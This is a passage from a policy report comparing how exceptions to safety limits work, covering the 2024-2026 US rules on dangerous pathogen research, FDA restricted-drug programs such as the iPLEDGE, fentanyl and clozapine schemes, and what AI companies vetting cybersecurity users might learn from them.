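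That licensing program also shows how a limit on waivers can affect what a rule covers. When a new disease emerges, HHS can add the pathogen to the list of those that need a license. But hospitals and testing labs would then face extra reports and inspections during the outbreak, and the law lets HHS waive these duties for at most 60 days. Such a short limit is usually a safeguard, but here it gave officials a reason to keep the COVID-19 virus off the list altogether. In November 2021 HHS listed only certain lab-made hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus.

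### The 2024 policy

COVID-19 also exposed a problem with P3CO's definition, which required high virulence. The disease kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it caused a devastating pandemic, and the definition could miss the next pathogen like it. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that a federal advisory board had proposed extending the reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

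In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules for dual-use research with those for "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The policy sent more experiments to special review but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Funding agencies would still have decided which experiments qualified for the toughest scrutiny.

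Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pushed for tighter rules for more than a decade, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would get no detailed information about the risky projects.

The people who had to apply the policy found it much less clear. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's goals but complained about undefined terms and the lack of practical examples. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. The participants were invited and were not a representative sample, but the system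 depends on people in jobs like theirs.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for officials to revise or replace it, so there was little chance to see how it would work.

### The 2025 order and the 40 suspended grants

Executive Order 14292 used a broader definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and suspended federal funding for it until a new policy was ready. It also ended funding for this research in "countries of concern" such as China. The new policy was due by September 2, 2025, but arrived almost eleven months late.

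In the meantime, NIH had to apply the order's definition to its existing grants. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending 40 projects, and few people liked the list. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause the kind of dangerous outbreak the order was meant to prevent. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

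Almost no virus research was on the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified" the order by failing to report their own projects. He thought dozens of studies on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition.

Ebright offers no direct evidence of motive, and the staff may have honestly believed that their projects weren't dangerous enough to count. But a list that includes tuberculosis and almost no virology is hard to explain by risk alone. NIH staff seem to have applied the same definition very differently. No review board had voted on any of these projects, so the outcome depended entirely on which staff members flagged which projects.

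### What the July 2026 policy bans

The United States Government (2026) dated its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* July 20 and released it on July 28. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the United States and abroad. It uses a two-part definition. First, the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

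- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- weakening the immune response or a vaccine's protection against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
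- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Examples include trade losses for a farm commodity and a surge of patients that stops hospitals from working properly. Effects on tourism, hunting and fishing can also count.

The second part matters because the first covers so much ordinary biology. For example, a lab that adapts a human virus to infect mice, so it can test a vaccine on them, changes which species the virus infects. The ban would apply only if the work could also seriously harm society, but "could" sets no minimum probability.

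"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is a third category, between banned and ordinary research. Federal agencies may fund it once a new review board has checked that it doesn't meet the definition of the banned kind. Under the policy, an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The ban requires a "substantial risk", which the policy never defines. So whether the bird flu experiment goes to the board or is banned may depend on the difference between a non-trivial likelihood and a substantial risk.

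The policy exempts purely computational research from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that officials will instead monitor how biologists use AI. If someone plans to make a computer-designed pathogen in a lab, the ordinary rules apply.

### Review under the new policy

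The virologist must now state in writing whether the experiment is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and an official at the university certifies the application. If the experiment may qualify, the virologist and a university committee of at least five experts compare its risks and benefits before they apply. If the agency is interested, the virologist and the committee prepare a fuller assessment and a risk mitigation plan for the board.

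The board should answer within 90 days where practicable. Its members come from fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, and the government must publish their names. If the agency funds the project, the university committee checks at least once a year that the lab is following the plan. If the work seems to meet the definition of banned research, the virologist must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

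Earlier risk mitigation plans were meant to make risky research safe enough to do. Under the new policy, the plan must ensure that the lab does no banned research. The policy also states that it is "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potentially dangerous research. That contradicts the policy's own table, which permits potentially dangerous research after review. The contradiction looks like a drafting mistake, but a cautious university lawyer could reasonably worry about it.

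Potentially dangerous projects must now go before a single government-wide board whose members must not have conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set up the board, officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations, so the agency that wants to fund a project still makes the final decision. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya's claim that funders would no longer grade their own work, which Huxiu reports he made in The Wall Street Journal, is therefore partly true.

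### Whether the ban allows a waiver

As written, the policy bars federal funding for all research that meets the definition of the banned kind, and it has no waiver.

Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH until August 2025, told Britschgi that much of the dispute among officials during drafting was about waivers and whether parts of the government could "bypass the whole process on national security grounds".

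The final text offers only a faster review. If the benefits exceed the risks and the work is either necessary in a declared health or farming emergency or critical to national security, an agency head can ask the board to decide within 30 days. The agency head must first consult two White House officials. Approval does not override other policies, so on an ordinary reading it can't permit banned research.

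A footnote to the definition may be more useful to someone who wants an exception. It says that some research will help to develop vaccines and treatments, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm to society. If a large enough benefit means that the consequences no longer count as seriously negative, the same experiment could be banned when a lab does it out of curiosity but permitted when it might lead to a vaccine. In the second case, officials would have decided that the ban never applied, so they wouldn't call it a waiver or have to explain why they had made an exception.

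The ban also applies only to federally funded research. A company that takes no federal money may continue its work, although the government strongly encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that refusing could affect its eligibility for future grants and contracts. A university with federal life-science funding must report dangerous research that it pays for from other sources, but the policy does not forbid that research outright. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all such research.

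### Penalties and audits

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. Every grant will state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who get federal money by deception. The government can also hold a university responsible for a violation by one of its scientists.

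The penalties apply to failing to "recognize and report" banned research that arises unexpectedly, and such a failure could be an honest mistake. A virologist who reports such a result has to halt the project. Keeping quiet allows the project to continue but risks five years without grants, so it is attractive only if nobody is likely to check.

The policy therefore lets the board randomly audit up to 25% of "negative attestations" each year, in which researchers declare that their work is not covered. Funding agencies must also look for risky projects that applicants failed to identify. These checks are the best answer so far to projects that nobody refers, since P3CO's panel had to wait for a funder to send it a case. But 25% is a maximum, so the board could audit 1% and still comply.

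The agencies had until October 2026 to set up the board and until November to publish detailed guidance, although another passage of the policy sets the guidance deadline in January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all the projects NIH had flagged stay on hold until the board and the guidance are in place.

### Objections to the wording

Even some supporters of tighter control think the policy is too vague. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict what the experiments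 will produce.

Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology worried that fear of penalties would lead researchers to avoid useful work. He preferred investment in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The government denies that the policy is vague. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the HHS office that coordinated the earlier reviews, says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with "a single, clear standard". In HHS's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research*, HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised "clear, enforceable safeguards". Officials also stress that the policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and treatments.

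The policy clearly states who must sign which form and what happens to someone who signs a false one, but it does not clearly define which experiments are banned, and this was the objection to it. The July 2026 text has the same kind of problem as P3CO's phrase "reasonably anticipated", but it also imposes a ban and a five-year penalty.

Supporters' better argument for broad wording is that a definition based on consequences can cover a threat its authors didn't foresee. Lists of named pathogens are easy to follow, but nobody could have listed the COVID-19 virus before it appeared. Someone has to interpret a broad definition, though, and scientists need to know in advance how it will be interpreted. The agencies could help by publishing worked examples, as the biosafety officers asked in 2024. The board must report publicly each year on its recommendations, and if it includes its reasons,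 researchers could learn from earlier cases how the definition is applied.

### Why a ban followed the reviews

After 2017, the US government replaced case-by-case review of dangerous pathogen research with a ban, which shows that exceptions do not always weaken the limits they came from. Officials announced the change openly and gave their reasons. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

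Distrust of the old reviews partly explains the ban. The auditors' criticism was public by early 2023, and the Biden administration had already tried to tighten the rules. Kennedy justified the ban partly by citing earlier "weak oversight". People lost faith in the reviews because of the research they believed the P3CO panel had never seen, not because it had approved too much. The panel saw only four projects, and none got through unchanged.

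The government's choice of a ban makes sense only to someone who thinks that no reviewer should ever approve this research, because its benefits can't justify its risks. Distrust of the reviews alone doesn't explain the ban, since creating a stronger reviewer would have addressed most of the complaints about P3CO. In March 2025, members of Congress introduced bills to create an independent board with power over funding.

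That belief stems largely from the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. Kennedy and Bhattacharya had both said that gain-of-function research created the virus. When Trump signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said that such research "does not protect us from pandemics". Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction*, which favors a natural origin, describes the order as part of a political push for the lab-leak theory. The restrictions on work in China are consistent with that account, but also with ordinary security concerns.

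Worries about this research led to a pause in 2014, before the pandemic, so the COVID-19 dispute can't be the whole explanation. Most likely, years of poorly documented reviews left NIH with little evidence to defend case-by-case approval, and officials who blamed such research for the pandemic then had the power to end it. Better records might not have changed those officials' minds, but they would have let everyone else judge whether the reviews had failed.

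The ban may not last, because it is an executive policy. The White House must review it at least every four years, and a later administration could replace it, as the current one replaced the 2024 policy.

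## Restricted distribution of dangerous drugs in the United States

Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, doctors can usually prescribe it to anyone. For a small number of dangerous drugs, the FDA restricts who may prescribe, dispense and take them. A restricted drug program can check a patient every month, and the pharmacy can withhold the next dose if anything required is missing. By comparison, federal reviewers of pathogen research check a project before it starts and then about once a year.

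### Thalidomide's return in 1998

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in dozens of countries gave thalidomide to pregnant women for nausea and insomnia. More than 10,000 children had severe birth defects as a result, often missing or shortened limbs. The drug never reached the US market because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data.

In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful skin complication of leprosy. A single dose early in pregnancy could harm a fetus, so in addition to a warning on the label, the FDA required the manufacturer, Celgene, to register every prescriber, pharmacy and patient. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception. Each prescription covered at most four weeks' supply and could not be refilled.

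These rules controlled the risk of pregnancy and let doctors decide which patients to treat. US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved (off-label prescribing), and much of the thalidomide soon went to people with cancer. Patients who took the tests and used contraception were equally safe whether they had cancer or leprosy, so off-label prescribing didn't defeat the program.

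### What a REMS can require

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety program that the FDA can require for a drug with serious risks. The manufacturer designs and runs the program, and the FDA approves the design. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA a general power to require these programs, after many people who took the painkiller Vioxx died of heart attacks and strokes.

The mildest programs consist of leaflets for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest contain what the law calls "elements to assure safe use". The FDA may impose these only if it would otherwise refuse to approve the drug or take it off the market. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), a report by federal inspectors, lists the options:

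- Prescribers must have particular training, experience or certification.
- Only certified pharmacies, clinics or hospitals may dispense the drug.
- Patients may get the drug only in certain places, such as a hospital.
- Patients must show that they can use it safely, for example with a laboratory result.
- Doctors must monitor each patient during treatment.
- Each patient must join a registry.

Each requirement must address a specific risk without unduly burdening patients' access to the drug. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an FDA explanation for physicians, reported about 75 programs in late 2014, 39 of which had these stricter elements.

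The manufacturer of a brand-name drug must also assess the program on a schedule, normally by 18 months, three years and seven years after approval. The FDA often asks for yearly assessments for the riskiest drugs. It can fine a manufacturer up to $250,000 for each violation of its program, or declare the drug "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell.

A strict REMS is a conditional restriction. The patient is the applicant and the test result is the evidence. The pharmacist makes a fresh decision each time. (The FDA has a separate process, in which it grants nearly every request, for patients who want a drug it hasn't approved at all.)

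### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin clears severe acne that other treatments can't, but it can cause miscarriages and birth defects of the brain, heart and face. It went on sale in the United States in 1982 as Accutane. The early precautions relied on doctors, pharmacists and patients to cooperate. From 1988 the manufacturer gave doctors warning material and consent forms. From 2002 doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to show that the patient had met the conditions, including negative pregnancy tests, and pharmacists were supposed to refuse prescriptions without one. Nobody compared the stickers with laboratory results, and patients could decline to take part in the survey that tracked pregnancies.

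A year later, the number of reported pregnancies had hardly changed. The FDA's advisers recommended a mandatory registry in 2004, and a system called iPLEDGE replaced the stickers in March 2006. It covers every prescriber, pharmacy and patient. Under its original rules, a patient who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting and another each month, and normally had to use two forms of contraception. The doctor entered the result in a central database, which the pharmacist had to consult before dispensing. The patient could get no more than 30 days' supply and had seven days to collect it.

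Pregnancies continued after iPLEDGE began in 2006. Reports to the FDA peaked that year and ran at roughly 200 to 300 a year from 2011 to 2017. The peak may only mean that the new system detected pregnancies the old one had missed, and the later fall may partly reflect fewer patients or less reporting. Kaiser Permanente patients in Southern California had about 3.1 pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under the sticker scheme and 2.7 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could be due to chance. A monthly pregnancy test can lead to treatment being stopped early in a pregnancy but can't prevent one, and pharmacists can't check whether a couple used contraception.

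The burden of the system became obvious on December 13, 2021, when iPLEDGE moved to a new website. Doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, and callers waited hours to reach the help line. Pharmacies could no longer get authorization the old way. Some patients ran out of the drug, and others missed the seven-day window and had to take another pregnancy test. The problems lasted for weeks. The software failure interrupted people's treatment even if they had followed every rule, though it is unclear how many people this affected.

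In 2023 the FDA told the manufacturers to relax several requirements. One had made patients who missed their first collection window wait at least 19 days for another pregnancy test.

The move to iPLEDGE was a tightening, meaning a revision that makes a limit stricter. Officials publicly made the change because the voluntary precautions had not reduced pregnancies, but the evidence that the stricter rule worked better is weak.

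### Fentanyl for patients who could not safely take it

Fast-acting fentanyl comes as lozenges, tablets and sprays that patients absorb through the mouth or nose. It is 50 to 100 times more powerful than morphine. The FDA approved it for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. Such patients are "opioid-tolerant", which the label defines as a week or more on a daily dose equal to at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine. The drug can stop a patient's breathing if they don't have that tolerance.

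A REMS for all these products began in March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to take training, and patients had to sign a form stating they understood the risks.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, in the medical journal JAMA, 2019) examined how the program had worked. The researchers obtained 3,812 pages of FDA documents through a freedom of information request and another 1,065 on appeal. The documents included six assessments by the manufacturers and the FDA's replies. The researchers did no new statistical analysis.

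In the manufacturers' survey a year after the program started, 87% of prescribers knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, well above the 65% that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to call adequate. But each survey closed at around 300 responses, and only about 6% of the prescribers contacted over five years had answered before the surveys closed.

By contrast, the manufacturers' four-year report, which used insurance claims, classified 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, as not opioid-tolerant. A year later the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product. The four-year analysis counted patients as tolerant only if they had filled a prescription for at least seven days of sufficient opioids just before the fentanyl. That method could miss drugs that patients got in a hospital or paid for in cash, though only a large error would account for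 thousands of cases. The FDA later asked the manufacturers to validate the method.

Another inspectors' report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), gives 42% for the same four-year assessment. Neither publication explains the difference.

### Five years of requests for better data

After the first yearly assessment, manufacturers and some doctors complained that the program restricted clinical judgment too much. In response, the FDA changed the form doctors had to sign. It replaced the sentence "My patient is opioid tolerant" with one that began "I understand that patients considered opioid tolerant are" and listed the qualifying doses. Because the new sentence made no claim about the particular patient, a doctor could sign it truthfully and then prescribe fentanyl to someone who had never taken an opioid.

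In 2014 the FDA asked the manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance. In 2015 it asked for an analysis of insurance claims, and in 2016 for a more detailed one. In December 2017 it concluded that the program was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives". The changes the FDA did make generally came after it had taken eight to ten months to reply.

The manufacturers' group was responsible for finding doctors who broke the rules, and it could suspend them. It relied on sources such as reports to its call center and its own enrollment database. According to Rollman and colleagues, the group reported no cases of doctors prescribing to patients without tolerance and removed no doctors for doing so, even after its own claims analysis had found almost 13,000 such patients.

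The FDA had some reasons for moving slowly. The HHS Office of Inspector General explained that the agency wanted sound data before it acted and that its main penalties were blunt. Declaring the drugs misbranded could have cut off cancer patients who needed them. But the FDA could have restored the old sentence on the form without denying the drugs to anyone who qualified for them.

### A study with a baseline

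The JAMA study shows how many patients lacked tolerance, but not whether the program reduced that number. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, used claims from Medicare's drug benefit for 2010 to 2014 to compare prescribing before and after March 2012. The team, which included an FDA researcher, extended the earlier trend forward and measured how far actual prescribing departed from it.

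Before the program, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. When the program started, that share fell by about six percentage points, and it kept falling. The two studies are consistent, since a program can reduce unsafe prescribing and still leave a great deal of it. Their percentages aren't directly comparable, because Fleischman and colleagues looked back as far as 90 days for evidence of tolerance and so counted fewer patients as lacking it.

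Total prescribing initially fell by 27%, and the percentage drop was almost the same for patients with and without cancer. The extra paperwork therefore deterred the patients the drug was meant for about as much as other patients. From mid-2013, prescribing climbed back to nearly its old level, although fewer doctors were writing prescriptions.

The recovery coincided with rising sales of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Its manufacturer reportedly helped doctors and patients through the program's requirements, making the safety paperwork part of its sales effort. In 2019 a federal jury found company executives guilty of bribing medical practitioners to prescribe the spray off-label.

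### Tighter checks, then no product

In December 2020 the FDA approved a stricter program, described in FDA's *Questions and Answers*. Doctors had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and the pharmacy had to verify it before dispensing. A new registry would record overdoses and other harm. The rules took full effect on March 29, 2021, and FDA's *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021* (2021) acknowledges complaints about the rollout.

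The manufacturers stopped production in September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs. The FDA did not ask them to stop. The stricter rules may have contributed, but the criminal cases and the wider decline in opioid use may have too.

Between 2012 and 2017, the main outcome was that patients without opioid tolerance got the drug even though the rule still required tolerance. The FDA never accepted this as normal, since it kept asking about it and eventually tightened the checks.

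The FDA's handling of prescriptions for patients without cancer comes closer to erosion. The program's original goal was to supply the drugs "only to appropriate patients", and FDA reviewers had worried for years about doctors who prescribed them for back pain. At a public meeting in 2018, the FDA said the program was not necessarily intended to restrict off-label prescribing. The goals proposed in 2019 left out "appropriate patients". The change was a revision because the FDA made its position public, but the agency had let people believe for seven years that the limit was broader.

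### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia. As many as a third of people with the illness don't get well on other drugs, and clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for them, according to *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*. Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. The risk is greatest in the first few months of treatment but never disappears.

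The United States has tied the use of clozapine to blood tests since the drug came on the market. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* describes a schedule of weekly tests for six months, tests every two weeks for the next six months, and monthly tests for as long as treatment lasts. The doctor entered each result in a database, and the pharmacy withheld the drug if the record was out of date.

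A late result could therefore stop treatment even if the patient's blood was fine. Interrupting clozapine is more serious than interrupting acne treatment, because a patient who misses it for two days or more normally has to start again at a low dose, and psychosis can return in the meantime. People with severe schizophrenia may also find it particularly hard to get to a laboratory every week.

The manufacturers launched a new version of the system on November 15, 2021, a month before the iPLEDGE failure. It had so many problems that within four days the FDA announced it would not enforce some of the requirements, so pharmacies could dispense without the system's authorization. This temporary relief was in effect a waiver for everyone with no end date, and it was still in place three years later.

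The FDA then worked with Brigham and Women's Hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs to study whether the program was still needed, using large databases of medical records and insurance claims covering 20 years. One study listed in the FDA's briefing document compared hospital stays linked to neutropenia among people starting clozapine and people starting olanzapine, another antipsychotic. Others looked at how often doctors ran the tests.

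FDA (2025) concluded that more doctors now understand the risk and the need for tests than in 1989. Its announcement does not give the share of patients who had their tests on time, which would help readers judge that conclusion. Patients and caregivers had also told the agency that the program sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

The manufacturers' group, CPMG (2024), pointed out that enrollment in the new system matched or exceeded earlier levels and that the database helped participants document their tests. But an expert panel was not persuaded that the program was necessary. Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (2024) quotes one member, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, who wanted better ways to support testing without a "punitive and technocratic approach". Most members still thought doctors should do the tests.

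On February 24, 2025, the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) announced that the agency no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine program. The program formally ended on June 13. The FDA still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacies no longer need the results to dispense the drug.

The FDA held a public meeting, published its reasons and revised the formal rule. The change could still be a mistake if doctors gradually stop testing now that nothing depends on it. To find out, researchers will need to count tests and serious infections as well as prescriptions.

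### How many programs met their goals

The three drugs were not unusual in being hard to assess. In 2013 the HHS Office of Inspector General reported on 49 programs whose assessments the FDA had reviewed. Inspectors relied on the FDA's own conclusions:

| Strictest element | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
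| Communication plan for doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 |

Only one of the 19 programs with the strictest elements met all its goals. The other 18 may still have protected patients, because a program counted as falling short if it missed any goal. The most common problem was that patients or doctors didn't know enough about the risks.

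Manufacturers had left out requested information in 23 of the 49 scheduled assessments, and the FDA had no power to punish them for it. Ten assessments were late, and the FDA had never used its power to punish lateness. Inspectors who compared successive assessments found that 19 of 22 problems the FDA had noted in one were still there in the next. The law also required the FDA to evaluate the strict elements of at least one drug a year, but it had done so once in almost four years.

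The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2020 report covered only two opioid programs, so it can't show whether the overall success rate had improved. It found that the FDA had not yet carried out three of the seven recommendations from 2013, including one that the agency act when a program missed its goals.

### Why success is hard to judge

A baseline is a measurement taken before a program starts. Suppose 24% of fentanyl patients lack opioid tolerance under a program. The program has done some good if the share was 30% before it started, but none if it was 20%. Fleischman and colleagues could reconstruct the earlier share from Medicare claims, but regulators often have no similar data.

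When the FDA finally carried out its first required evaluation, for isotretinoin in 2011, officials and manufacturers said they had no data on how patients had used the drug before the program. They also couldn't separate the program's effects from other changes in use. The earlier sticker scheme counted pregnancies differently from iPLEDGE, which replaced it in 2006, so the pregnancy figures from before 2006 are a poor comparison.

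Even with baseline data, an agency may not be able to tell whether a program worked. The second opioid program in the 2020 report covered long-acting painkillers such as OxyContin and aimed to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths. The FDA had earlier data on these outcomes, and the numbers were falling. But they had started to fall before the program began, and states and other agencies were fighting the opioid crisis at the same time, so the FDA couldn't attribute the decline to the program.

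In 2018 the FDA replaced that goal with one about educating doctors, which is much easier to measure. The manufacturers had also missed their training targets, reaching 88,316 prescribers against a target of 192,000 in the last period inspectors examined. The training stayed voluntary, against the advice of most members of an FDA panel. Attendance figures also could not show whether the training reduced patient deaths.

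Comparison with similar drugs can help when earlier data are missing. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* examined 153,385 episodes of treatment with opioids labeled only for patients who already tolerate opioids. More than half of the patients had no evidence of tolerance in their records. Unsafe prescribing was therefore not limited to fast-acting fentanyl, and doctors' general habits may explain it better than the details of one program.

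### What AI companies could take from these programs

The doctor's statement that a patient is opioid-tolerant resembles a penetration tester's statement that a client has agreed to an attack. In both cases the seller relies on a signed statement about something it can't see, and it earns money by accepting it. The fentanyl manufacturers removed nobody for false or careless statements, but insurance claims later showed that patients often weren't opioid-tolerant. The fact that an AI company has revoked no approvals is therefore also weak evidence that the statements it accepted were true.

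AI companies have no equivalent of insurance claims, but they could create a modest one. Each month, a company could pick a random sample of approved testing firms and ask each for the signed scope of one recent job, with the client's name removed. An outside auditor could then compare that scope with the firm's prompts. This would reveal far less about clients than collecting every contract, and firms would know they might be checked.

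AI companies could also measure misuse before they change an access tier. When Anthropic opened its Mythos models to a wider group in October 2026, it could have published the rate of confirmed violations among existing users and promised to report it again six months later. The fentanyl program had a target for survey answers but none for harm, so nobody had agreed in advance how much harm would count as failure.

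The assessment schedule used for drugs would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 in less than ten months, about as long as the FDA sometimes took to respond to a fentanyl report. An AI access program would need an assessment for each major model and an outside reviewer with the power to demand missing data. The fentanyl failures became public because manufacturers had to report to a government agency and researchers could then request the files.

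The legal duty to limit the burden on patients is worth copying too. It gave the FDA a reason to ask who was going without clozapine. AI companies admit that they wrongly refuse some applicants, but they don't publish how many, or what the refusals kept those people from doing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A pharmacist makes one decision about a month's supply of a drug, but an approved user of an AI model may send thousands of requests in a day, too many for a person to review. Software can check each request, so an AI company can monitor use more closely than a drug manufacturer, which doesn't know what happens after the patient goes home. However, a model's filter mostly has to judge text that the user wrote, whereas a drug program can rely on blood tests from a laboratory.

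Approving each job separately would be closer to how restricted drugs are dispensed. A security tester could have access to exploit-writing only while a client's contract lasts. An API key that expires after seven days doesn't set this limit, because the user can get a new key without showing that the job still exists. Ending access to a model also has less effect than ending a prescription, because a tester can copy a working exploit and keep it for years, while a patient eventually uses up the pills.

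Drug harms are easier to count than harms from AI-assisted hacking. A dangerously low white cell count shows up in a blood test, and the patient's record lists the drug. After a computer break-in, investigators may never learn which model, if any, was used to write the code, and some victims don't know that anyone broke in. The AI company has the prompts but usually can't see what the user did with the answers. It may report no harm from approved users because its vetting works or because nobody traced the attacks.

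Patients also want to be safe. Most isotretinoin patients don't want to expose a pregnancy to the drug, so reminders and tests help them do what they already intend. A criminal who applies for access to a model wants to get around the checks, and training the applicant won't change that. The fentanyl program is the closest parallel, because its checks depended heavily on the honesty of the people selling and prescribing the drug, and some of them were dishonest.

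When the clozapine system failed in 2021, the FDA could let pharmacies dispense without authorization because patients still had doctors who could order blood tests. But an AI company can't safely lift safeguards for everyone when its vetting system fails. It could pause new approvals and keep existing ones active for a few days, so that a hospital doesn't lose the model it is using to respond to a cyberattack.

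## How the cases compare, and how erosion could be measured

| Case | Who decides | Main evidence | When an exception ends | Public record | Appeal | What no approval unlocks | Direction of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | ID, professional credentials, attestations | No published date | Rules, no counts | None promised, but applicants can reapply | Extortion, denial of service, mass destruction | Wider access, some stricter checks |
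| OpenAI, cybersecurity | OpenAI | Identity and business checks, signed terms | No published date | Rules, no counts | None described | Attacks on live systems without authorization | Wider for firms, narrower for individuals |
| Federal approval of AI customers, June 2026 | Commerce Department and White House | Not published | No date set, but over within weeks | Letters quoted in the press | None reported for customers | Not published | Customer lists dropped, reviews of new models continue |
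| Anthropic's Pentagon terms | Anthropic, by contract | The agency's mission and legal authority | Not published | Little before the lawsuits | Negotiation, then the courts | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare | Looser, then a refusal to go further |
| New Orleans face searches | Police, with state examiners running the search | Request form and photo | After one search | Quarterly counts and outcomes | None reported | Tracking people in public | Ban lifted in 2022, rule unchanged since |
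| EU live face recognition | Court or independent authority | Objective evidence or clear indications | Time limit in each authorization | Yearly totals | Left to national law | Any purpose outside the Act's list | Too early to tell |
| Waivers for US agencies' AI | The agency's chief AI officer | Written assessment of the system | No set date | Summary and reasons for each waiver | None reported | Nothing named in advance | No trend reported |
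| Dangerous pathogen research | Funding agency, advised by a federal panel | Assessment of risks and benefits | With the grant, after yearly checks | General accounts of four cases | None reported | Since July 2026, federal funding for work that meets the ban's definition | Tighter |
| Restricted drugs | Doctor and pharmacist, under FDA rules | Test results, signed statements | Often with each prescription | Some assessments, released on request | None reported | For fentanyl, use without opioid tolerance | Tighter for fentanyl, lifted for clozapine |

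In most of these cases, whoever grants the exception has something to gain from it. Companies sell access, police want to find a suspect, and a funding agency already favors the research. Only the EU requires an independent decision on every exception.

Exceptions for a single event, such as a search or a prescription, tend to end on their own, while those for a person, company or piece of software usually have no end date. The AI companies publish their criteria but not their decisions, while the public bodies reveal more about their decisions. Almost none of them offer an appeal, so there is little record of wrongful refusals.

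The limits have not all moved in the same direction, so exceptions don't always lead to looser rules. But the last column mostly describes formal rules, and a limit can erode while its formal rule stays the same. Several of the cases also became well known because something went wrong, so they are not a random sample.

### Schauer: an exception is part of the rule

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Exceptions* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991) that it is largely an accident of language whether a qualification appears inside a rule or as an exception to it. A hospital admits the same people whether its sign reads "Staff only" or "No entry" with an exception for staff.

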